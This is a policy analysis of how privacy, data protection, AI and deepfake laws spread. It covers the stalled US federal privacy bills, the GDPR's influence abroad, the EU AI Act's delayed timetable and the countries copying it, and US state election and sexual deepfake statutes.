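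| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Pre-empted, with exceptions | Allowed for some violations | No vote in the full committee |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Pre-empted wherever they relate to the bill's provisions | Not allowed | Subcommittee hearing in June |

The 2022 bill went furthest. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote of the full chamber. Despite that committee vote, Quinlan (2026) writes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that the bill never left committee. Quinlan also quotes David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, who attributes some of the federal bills' failures to legislators from California and other states who did not want to lose their states' own laws.

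House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. It would cover companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and earn at least $25 million, along with some smaller companies that make much of their money from selling data (Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The bill would give consumers most of the rights common in state laws, including deletion, correction and an opt-out from targeted advertising. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce these rights.

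The parties divided sharply at the hearing on 3 June (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Republicans argued that businesses needed one national rule and that people in states without a law had no protection. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data, take away Californians' tool for deleting their data from every data broker at once, and invalidate state breach notification laws. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, but its consumer protection office also opposed the bill because it would prevent the state from passing a stronger law later (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026).

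Pre-emption and private lawsuits are difficult to settle separately. As in the debate over breach notification, businesses mainly want to replace the state laws, while many Democrats would accept that only in return for stronger protections, including a right to sue. The 2022 bill combined pre-emption with a limited right to sue as a compromise. The SECURE Data Act keeps pre-emption but drops the right to sue, which suits business groups but gives Democrats less reason to support it. Each new state law makes a deal harder to reach, because another state's legislators then have a law to defend.

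The spread of the lighter text may also have reduced the pressure on Congress. In 2003, marketers faced a California ban that would have ended a common practice on a fixed date. Most state privacy laws let companies keep collecting data and give them a year or more to prepare. Trade groups still complain about the cost of complying with many different laws, but they have faced no comparable deadline.

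In September 2026, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". Narrower rules have a better chance. In June, leading members of the House committee agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a bipartisan children's online safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

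## EU-style data protection and AI laws in other countries

Laws usually spread more slowly between countries than between American states, and data protection laws provide the longest record of the difference. A data protection law regulates how organisations collect, store, use and disclose information about identifiable people. By 2025 more than 170 countries had one, and many of the newer laws, like the American state privacy laws, borrow from the EU's GDPR. The EU enacted the AI Act in 2024, and by late 2026 only a handful of other governments had copied it.

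### From Sweden to 172 countries

The German state of Hesse enacted the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden enacted the first national one in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, regularly publishes counts of the countries with such laws. The total had reached 172 by March 2025 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*), an average of 3.3 new countries a year since Sweden's law and 5.4 a year since 2020.

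The table's figures up to 2019 come from Greenleaf and Cottier's *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*. The last row is the later total minus theirs, so it may include a few older laws that Greenleaf found later.

| Period | New countries | Running total | Annual adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | 10 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 1980s | 10 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 | 1.1% |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 | 2.6% |
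| 2010s | 62 | 142 | 5.8% |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 172 | 9–10% |

The adoption rates are based on a total of 214 countries and territories that could have a law. Greenleaf implied roughly that total in June 2025, when he wrote that, at 5.2 new countries a year, data protection laws could be universal in eight years. The early rates are a little too low because some of today's countries did not exist then.

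Since 2020, an average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted their first data protection law, more than the long-run average but fewer than the 6.2 a year in the 2010s. The annual adoption rate among countries without such a law still rose, because fewer of them remained.

The 10th country enacted a data protection law within seven years of Sweden, but it took about 41 years for half of the 214 countries to do so. *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (Greenleaf, 2015) listed 109 countries with laws in January 2015, and another 63 followed in the next ten years. By comparison, American breach notification laws reached half the states in three and a half years. The running total for data protection follows the early and middle parts of an S-shaped curve, which straight-line forecasts fit poorly. Projecting the 1980s pace of one country a year forward from 1990 would have given 40 countries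 by the end of 2009, when there were 80.

Greenleaf and Cottier, by contrast, extrapolated from a decade of fast growth and expected more than 200 countries to have data protection laws by the end of the 2020s if the trend continued. Greenleaf had counted 174 by November 2025, including Gambia, whose bill then still needed the president's assent. For the projection to hold, more than six new countries a year would now have to pass such laws.

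### Why other totals are lower

The privacy association IAPP has published totals of 137 and 144 countries for roughly the same period. Much of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a country. Greenleaf's 2015 tables include Hong Kong, Jersey, Greenland and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws. Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer, in *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, describe IAPP's 137 countries as 70 per cent of the world's nations, which implies a list of about 195 sovereign states.

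Greenleaf also includes laws that cover only companies, as in Singapore, or only public bodies, as in Yemen. These explain little of the gap, because he counts 166 comprehensive laws without them. Some more of the gap may arise because Greenleaf counts a law once the country has enacted it, while Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* refers to laws in effect. His 2015 tables include a Seychelles act of 2003 that had still not taken effect.

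Growth figures that mix these definitions are unreliable. Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer report an increase of 17 countries in seven years, from 120 in 2017 to 137. But Greenleaf's total at the start of 2017 was also 120, so their starting figure may include territories that their later one leaves out. By Greenleaf's definition, the total rose by 52 between the start of 2017 and March 2025.

Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* puts IAPP's newest total at 179 of 240 jurisdictions, a list that must include many territories. The total rose from 144 to 179 in little more than a year, and most of that increase probably comes from the longer list.

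The two sources also date individual countries differently. Greenleaf lists India from 2011, when its government issued privacy rules for companies under an older technology act, while Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer treat India's 2023 statute as its first comprehensive law. Greenleaf's method is better for finding when countries began to regulate personal data, and Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer's is better for finding when they adopted European-style laws.

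### First laws, revisions and company policies

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Writers credit it with prompting some countries to pass their first data protection laws and others to revise old ones, and with changing how companies treat customers outside Europe.

The examples in the table come from a map of the GDPR's influence published by CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The lags are in calendar years.

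| Country | Law | Year | Lag from the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | First comprehensive law | 2018 | 2 years |
| Kenya | First comprehensive law | 2019 | 3 years |
| Indonesia | First comprehensive law | 2022 | 6 years |
| India | First comprehensive law | 2023 | 7 years |
| Japan | Revision of a 2003 law | 2020 | 4 years |
| South Korea | Revision of a 2011 law | 2020 | 4 years |
| New Zealand | Replacement of a 1993 law | 2020 | 4 years |
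| Switzerland | Revision of a 1992 law | 2020 | 4 years |

These examples are not a representative sample. Greenleaf called CEPA's map "just ignorant" about the many African and Latin American countries with data protection laws, and thought it underestimated the GDPR's influence elsewhere.

Countries' first data protection laws vary in how closely they follow the GDPR. Officials in Brazil cited it as a model, but the country's law has different legal grounds for using data, different fines and different procedures for reporting breaches. India's act requires consent and gives people rights over their data, but it leaves out the GDPR's rules that organisations should collect no more data than they need and use it only for the purpose they stated. It also exempts much of the government.

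Passing a law also did not always lead to enforcement. Indonesia's act called for a supervisory body by 2024, but according to CEPA the government had not set one up by mid-2025. India took about two years to introduce the rules to bring its 2023 act into force.

The GDPR's influence is easier to see in revisions, because the old text can be compared with the new. Malaysia's 2024 amendments gave organisations 72 hours to report a data breach, the same deadline as in the GDPR. Greenleaf found in *Global data privacy laws 2021* that at least 13 countries updated or replaced their laws in 2019 and 2020, almost always under the GDPR's influence. Thirteen countries passed their first law in the same two years. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf judged that revisions had become more important than first laws. A count of first adoptions excludes these revisions, as it does the amendments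 to American breach notification laws.

Companies can also apply the GDPR's rules outside Europe without any new legislation, in which case there is no enactment date to record. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to its customers worldwide. That spring Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which put them beyond the regulation's reach. Voluntary compliance therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a country will legislate.

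### Adequacy decisions and the Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards beyond its borders. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules, and many find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. A company that already complies has less reason to oppose a similar law at home, and may welcome one that imposes the same costs on its local competitors.

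Governments also have a direct incentive to copy EU data protection law. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the European Commission has found equivalent to Europe's, a finding known as an adequacy decision. Companies elsewhere need special contracts or other safeguards for each transfer. A government can spare its companies these extra safeguards by enacting a law close enough to the GDPR.

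South Korea is the best example of reform leading to an EU adequacy decision. In 2020 it strengthened its law and put all its data protection authorities under one commission, and CEPA credits that amendment with earning the country the decision. Switzerland already had an adequacy decision, and its 2020 revision helped to keep it. Japan amended its law to bring it closer to the GDPR in 2020, a year after the European Commission had recognised it as adequate, so the amendments cannot have been meant to win recognition, although they may have been meant to keep it.

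The incentive seems weaker than the argument implies. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have an adequacy decision, so most countries with a data protection law have never received one. Argentina has had one since 2003 and Canada for about as long, but neither has passed the bills that would bring its law closer to the GDPR. The United States negotiated special arrangements for data transfers instead of passing a national privacy law, and negotiated a third after European judges struck down the first two.

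For a country with little hope of an adequacy decision, the GDPR may have been useful mainly as a model law that foreign companies already knew. CEPA thinks access to the European market was the likely motive in Kenya and Rwanda, but gives no direct evidence from the legislators.

### Laws older than the GDPR

Nearly four decades passed between Sweden's law and the first proposals for the GDPR, and much of the spread happened before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. About 120 of the 172 countries on Greenleaf's 2025 list had a law by the end of that year. Governments had their own reasons to act before there was a GDPR to copy. LINC's *1970-2021*, a history by the French data protection regulator's research unit, describes how legislators worried mainly about state registers in the 1970s and 1980s, and from the 1990s turned to companies' use of data.

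The number of countries passing their first data privacy law did not jump after the GDPR was adopted in 2016 or took effect in 2018, either. Greenleaf's total rose by 11 in 2015–16, by 12 in 2017–18 (*Global Data Privacy Laws 2019*, Greenleaf, 2019) and by 13 in 2019–20. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (MLex, 2023) reports 17 more between February 2021 and March 2023, and another 10 followed in the next two years. By contrast, American states passed 22 breach notification laws in the year of the ChoicePoint scandal, after passing none in the previous two years.

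The GDPR may still have had some effect. As the number of countries without a law shrank, the share of them adopting one each year rose from about 5 per cent in 2015–16 to about 12 per cent in 2021–23, then fell to 10 per cent. But this rate had also doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s, and more than doubled again in the 2000s, so it might have kept rising without the GDPR.

This objection applies to the GDPR, not to European influence in general. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already made adequacy a condition for free transfers. Argentina's adequacy decision dates from that period, and Turkey based its 2016 law on the directive. The GDPR also clearly affected the content of later laws. Greenleaf found in *Now 157 Countries* that most of the twelve countries that passed their first law between early 2021 and March 2022 had drawn substantially on it. The best reading of the record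 is that the GDPR changed the content of new laws and prompted revisions of old ones, but had much less effect on when countries first legislated.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council, signed it in June 2024, a little over three years later. The GDPR had taken more than four years, from January 2012 to April 2016.

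The act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and manipulation that causes harm. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI. During the negotiations, the Parliament and Council added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

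Each group of duties has its own starting date. The table draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency rules | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Prohibition of "nudification" apps | Not in the original act | December 2026 |
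| High-risk systems used on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The research service's timeline dates the adoption to 29 May, which must be a mistake, because Parliament had not yet voted.

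One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the high-risk rules and were still working on the rest.

Enforcement of other parts of the act widened on schedule. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and the new transparency rules took effect. But the high-risk rules apply to more kinds of business than any other part of the act, and foreign legislators have copied them most often.

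### AI statutes outside the EU

At least five other countries and territories had enacted a general AI statute by late 2026. The table gives their lags from June 2024, when the EU signed its act.

| Jurisdiction | Enacted | In force | Adoption lag | How far it follows the EU act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | January 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months | Partly: extra duties for "high-impact" systems, but no prohibited practices |
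| Japan | June 2025 | September 2025 | 12 months | Hardly: promotes AI, with no risk levels and no fines |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | January 2026 | 17 months | Fairly closely: risk levels and several of the same prohibitions |
| Vietnam | December 2025 | March 2026 | 18 months | Fairly closely: risk levels, with stricter duties for riskier systems |
| Taiwan | January 2026 | January 2026 | 19 months | Hardly: general principles, with risk levels left to ministries |

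The title of Bordoloi's *South Korea Passes World's First AI Laws* (2026) is wrong, since the EU passed its AI law seven months earlier. Peru passed a short law to promote the use of AI in July 2023, almost a year before the EU. As with Utah's Digital Signature Act, whether Peru or the EU counts as the first adopter depends on whether the forecast covers any AI statute or only those that regulate by risk.

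South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's more in its duties than in its penalties. Its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's largest fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Vietnam's AI law is the clearest case of imitation. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes it as the kind of law the EU pioneered. It sorts systems by the harm they could do and requires documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight for the riskier ones. Companies have 12 months to make existing systems comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

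These governments had more time to write their laws than the short lags in the table indicate. The EU's draft had been public since April 2021, and South Korean legislators had been considering their own AI bills for several years. Measured from the EU's proposal, the lags range from just under four years to just under five.

The annual adoption rate has been low so far. If 187 countries and territories outside the EU could have followed, five enactments in two and a half years is a rate of about 1.1 per cent, the same as for data protection laws in the 1990s. The rate is about 0.6 per cent if we count only South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, the three whose laws draw substantially on the EU's. At the higher rate, about two more countries would enact an AI statute each year. Any estimate from so few cases is rough, and data protection laws also spread slowly for their first two decades.

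### Bills that stalled in Canada and Brazil

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, fourteen months after the EU published its draft. The act would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems, but left much of the detail, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations. It was part of a larger bill that would also have replaced Canada's privacy law with a GDPR-style one. Both reforms died with the bill in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended.

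Brazil's bill, which sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU act does, got further. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but the lower house has not yet voted on it. In June 2026 the house's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

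Brazil's AI bill was still in the lower house in early November. One of its more contentious provisions would make AI developers pay the owners of copyright works (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The EU act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Brazil's bill is modelled on the EU act but goes further on an issue where developers have a great deal of money at stake.

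Brazil enacted its data protection law about 28 months after the EU adopted the GDPR. By November 2026, 29 months after the EU signed the AI Act, Brazil's AI bill had not become law. Brazil is only slightly behind its earlier pace, so the bill might still become law without an unusual delay.

Other countries that borrowed from the GDPR have not tried to copy the AI Act. China's 2021 data protection law resembles the GDPR, but *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes its AI rules as separate regulations on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting minors. Singapore, which tightened its data protection law in 2020 and 2021, relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular industries. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, Simpson and Denney, 2023), which IAPP updated in October 2026, finds no standard approach and notes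 that most governments begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy rather than a statute. These strategies and policies may be early steps towards legislation or substitutes for it.

### Less reason to copy the AI Act

The AI Act offers other governments no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A Korean or Brazilian company selling a high-risk system in the EU must meet the same requirements whether or not its own government has copied the act. The nearest thing to a reward for copying it is a provision that lets the EU recognise testing bodies in countries that have signed an agreement with it, which would save companies some inconvenience at most.

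Governments also see more economic risk in AI laws than in data protection laws. Many hope to build an AI industry and fear that strict rules would drive developers abroad. Japan's AI law is mainly meant to promote AI, and critics worried that South Korea's law could stifle development even though it is a much lighter version of the EU rules. Data protection laws impose costs too, but by 2016 most countries with a large economy already had one, so a government that adopted or tightened its own was following its competitors.

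Companies may spread parts of the AI Act to other countries without new legislation there. A developer usually sells the same general-purpose model in many countries, so the documentation and risk assessments it prepares for the EU will cover the model that customers elsewhere use. With high-risk systems such as recruitment software, a company can test and document only the version it sells in the EU. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely for the rules on models than for the rules on high-risk systems, which Vietnam and Brazil have imitated.

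### How the EU's delay affected imitation

There is little evidence so far that the postponement stopped any country from legislating. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, two days after Kazakhstan's president signed his country's law and three weeks before Vietnam's legislature passed its own. Reports from Brazil attribute the delay there to negotiations between the two chambers and to the elections.

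The EU's postponement gave opponents of such laws a precedent. On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked the government for an 18-month moratorium. This was close to the 16-month delay the EU planned for its rules on most high-risk systems. Vietnam's law took effect on schedule, but its grace periods already gave many companies most of the time they wanted.

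The delay also leaves other governments unsure what they would be copying. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. If she is right, the EU may have to amend the rules again, and a country that has copied the 2024 text would have a version that the EU no longer uses. That country would also have to enforce the requirements without the technical standards that the EU considered necessary for its own companies.

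Governments that want to see how the AI Act works before legislating will have to wait even longer. The GDPR took effect on schedule, two years after adoption, and other countries could soon see how companies and regulators coped. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until three and a half years after the EU signed it, so a legislature that wants a year of evidence about them cannot have it before December 2028.

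## Deepfake laws in the US states

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they didn't. In *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation*, a memo for Wyoming's legislators, Wangen (2024) found that American states have mostly regulated two uses of deepfakes. Election deepfake laws cover fabricated campaign material and usually require a label. Sexual deepfake laws prohibit fabricated nude or sexual images of adults, children or both.

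US states enacted their first election deepfake laws and first sexual deepfake laws in 2019. Both kinds spread slowly until 2023 and very quickly afterwards. By July 2026, 33 states had enacted an election deepfake law and 48 had enacted a sexual deepfake law.

### Election deepfakes

Texas acted first, in June 2019, making it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result (LexisNexis' *Deepfakes Emerging Issue in State Legislatures*). California followed in October with a 60-day window, and then no state passed another such law for three and a half years. The table uses the months of enactment in the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a campaign group that supports these laws.

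| Year | States | Number | Running total | Annual adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Texas, California | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2020–22 | None | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 3 | 5 | 6% |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 16 | 21 | 36% |
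| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 7 | 28 | 24% |
| 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 5 | 33 | 23% |

Two of the 33 states no longer have a law in effect. Massachusetts enacted one on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, with a clause that repealed it on 1 February 2025. The state's House passed two replacement bills in February 2026, but the Senate had not acted on them by late August (Curi and Deehan, 2026, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*). A court struck down Hawaii's law.

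Published totals treat Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws have lapsed, inconsistently. In May 2025, Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* called Montana the 25th state, a count that includes both. *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, gave 28 for January 2026. In May 2026, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* called Maryland the 30th. Four states had enacted laws since January, so Public Citizen must have stopped counting Massachusetts and Hawaii. The rise from 28 to 30 therefore understates adoption over those months by half. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, gives both totals, 33 states that have enacted a law and 31 without those two. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing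 Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, still put the number at 31 on election day in November 2026.

### Sexual deepfakes

In March 2019 Virginia extended its criminal ban on "revenge porn", the sharing of someone's sexual images without consent, to cover deepfakes. California let victims sue that October, and New York did the same in November 2020, according to LexisNexis (2021). By the start of 2024 about ten states had such a law. The table's later totals for sexual deepfakes come from Ballotpedia, including its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

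| Date | States with an election deepfake law | States with a sexual deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | 5 | About 10 |
| January 2025 | 21 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 28 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 33 | 48 |

In the first half of 2025, 13 of the 18 states without a sexual deepfake law (72 per cent) enacted one. In the fastest year for breach notification laws, 45 per cent of the states still without one enacted one. Only Ohio and New Mexico now lack a sexual deepfake law, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Ryan reports that 36 states cover both children and adults, which leaves 12 that cover only one group.

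| Kind of law | First state | 10th state | 25th state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Texas, June 2019 | March 2024 (4.8 years) | May 2025 (5.9 years) |
| Sexual deepfakes | Virginia, March 2019 | About mid-2023 (4.3 years) | About June 2024 (5.3 years) |

The dates for sexual deepfakes are estimates based on the order of enactments in *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, and on lists that disagree about which laws count. For example, WashU Law's *Explicit Images* includes a Wyoming amendment from 2021, while Rosen's *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) names Wyoming among twenty states that had not acted. It is also unclear whether to count Louisiana's first law, from 2023, which protected only minors. Counting these laws differently could move either date by a few months.

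The choice of starting date greatly affects the measured lags. Some states have prohibited computer-generated sexual images of children since the 1990s, but Ballotpedia counts such laws only if legislators introduced them in 2019 or later. Measuring from the oldest of these laws would add more than twenty years to every lag.

### Four slow years and a surge

Both kinds of deepfake law took longer to reach 10 and 25 states than breach notification laws, which reached 10 states 2.7 years after the first state adopted one and 25 states after 3.5 years. Like the breach laws, they then spread in a burst.

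Sexual deepfakes were doing harm well before the burst of state laws. A Reddit user posted the first ones in late 2017, according to Rosen, and by January 2018 another user had built an application that automated the process. *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground* (2021) reports that in October 2020 researchers discovered a free app that had produced fake nude images of nearly 700,000 women. As with identity theft before 2005, the growing problem was not enough to make most legislatures act.

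Image generators and voice-cloning tools that anyone could use became widely available from 2022. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, from a University of Denver project that tracks AI bills, attributes a rise in deepfake bills to these tools, from one in 2022 to 59 in 2023. Those figures cover only states whose legislative sessions follow the calendar year. The number of bills probably did rise, but CAID's counts are too low. It found only 42 bills for 2024, although Ballotpedia had counted 52 deepfake laws enacted by 10 July of that year.

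Several scandals followed within three months. In November 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that students at a New Jersey high school had shared AI-generated nude images of classmates, including a 14-year-old. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice telling them not to vote (NewsNation's *What to know about how lawmakers are addressing deepfakes*). Fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online the same month. By early February, legislators in both Republican and Democratic states were advancing deepfake bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Target AI Deepfakes in Taylor Swift Aftermath* (2024).

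The scandals came at a good time for legislation because most legislatures had just opened their sessions. The 10th state enacted an election deepfake law two months after the robocall, and the 25th enacted one after sixteen months. For breach notification laws, the equivalent lags after ChoicePoint's disclosure were four and thirteen months.

The robocall was only one cause. Michigan had already enacted its law in November 2023, and Wisconsin's legislators had introduced a bill that month. The coming presidential election also gave every legislature a deadline. The election cannot explain why seven states acted in 2025, but the legislative calendar explains the timing for some of them. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota held no regular session in 2024, so 2025 was their first opportunity after the scandals, and all three enacted both kinds of law that year.

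The states where the scandals happened were not especially quick to pass laws. New Hampshire enacted its election deepfake law in July 2024, after at least 17 other states. New Jersey passed its sexual deepfake law in April 2025 and was the 33rd state to do so, according to Pluribus News. National news coverage seems to have mattered more than having a local victim.

### Few opponents

Most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share the material and require little of technology companies. Election deepfake laws typically exempt news organisations and online platforms, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Privacy laws, by contrast, threatened the advertising revenue of companies that could afford hundreds of lobbyists. Free speech groups raised the main objections to deepfake laws. Governors vetoed election deepfake bills in Louisiana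 in 2024 and Virginia in 2025, but Louisiana enacted one two years after the veto there.

Legislators also had a personal interest in these bills. Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, transcribed committee hearings on election deepfake bills and found that legislators worried about their own reputations as well as election security. The Brennan Center's *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) noted that legislators paid less attention to other ways AI might harm democracy.

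Both parties passed these laws. Of the 174 deepfake laws that states enacted between 2019 and July 2025, Ballotpedia attributes 80 to states under full Republican control, 69 to states under full Democratic control and 25 to divided governments. Nearly half of the 174 laws had sponsors from both parties. Like breach notification and privacy laws, deepfake laws are an exception to the party pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found for the 2010s.

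Groups on both sides of politics offered model laws. The conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted two model bills on sexual deepfakes in December 2023 (*Protecting Taylor Swift and All Americans from Illegal Deepfakes*, 2024), and Public Citizen also wrote one. It is unclear how many legislators used them. States did not converge on one text, at least for elections. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Underhill and Kuckuk, 2025), a presentation to Vermont's legislature by two staff members of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists five terms that states use for the same thing, including "synthetic media" and "doctored media". Terms did not vary in this way among states that copied the uniform act on electronic signatures.

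Most states adopted their laws with little evidence that they worked. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) noted that legislators in 25 states were considering new proposals despite little sign that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. Underhill and Kuckuk told Vermont's legislators that research had not clearly shown that labels work, but Vermont still enacted a law the following March. As with the spam laws, legislators were responding more to a worrying problem than to other states' results.

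### Amending a crime that already existed

Many states needed only to amend an existing statute to cover deepfakes. By June 2025 every state had a law against revenge porn, according to Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States*, and all had laws against sexual images of children. Illinois added the term "digitally altered sexual image" to a law that already let victims sue. ArcaMax's *States race to restrict deepfake porn as it becomes easier to create* reports that Indiana, New York and Virginia extended their revenge porn laws, while Florida, South Dakota and Washington widened their definitions of child pornography. About three-quarters of the 32 states on WashU Law's list have at least one law that amends an older one in this way.

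An amendment of this kind is quick to draft and put into effect because the state does not have to create an agency or write detailed regulations, and companies rarely need time to prepare. Indiana's amendment took effect on 12 March 2024, within a week of the end of the session that passed it. Broader AI statutes usually need a new regulatory scheme, and far fewer states have enacted them. MultiState also reports that legislators have had success with narrow deepfake bills but difficulty with general AI bills.

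The form of the law only partly explains how fast deepfake laws spread. Goldberg concluded that existing election laws, which deal with matters such as voter intimidation and fraudulent fundraising, did not cover most deepfakes, so states had to write new rules. Even so, election deepfake laws took only about eight months longer than sexual deepfake laws to spread from the first state to the 25th. A narrow target and weak opposition may matter as much as having an existing crime to build on. The gap widened later, when sexual deepfake laws reached nearly every state and election deepfake laws ran into constitutional problems.

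### Election deepfake laws in court

California's governor signed two strict laws on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 prohibited the malicious distribution of certain deceptive election material for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued the same day.

On 2 October a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks but wrote that the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" and stifled humour and political debate. In August 2025 he made that order permanent. He also barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against the platforms X and Rumble, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed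 in September 2025. The count of 31 states still includes California because it has other election deepfake laws that the case did not concern.

The rulings did not stop the spread. Thirteen states enacted their first election deepfake law after October 2024. The rulings also did not clearly change what states enacted, because most states had already chosen to require disclosure, which is easier to defend than a ban. In April 2025, Underhill and Kuckuk listed 21 states that required a disclosure and two, Minnesota and Texas, that prohibited certain deepfakes outright. Nine more states have acted since, and NCSL's count of June 2026, as reported in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), implies that eight of them chose disclosure, so the share of states choosing it stayed at about nine in ten.

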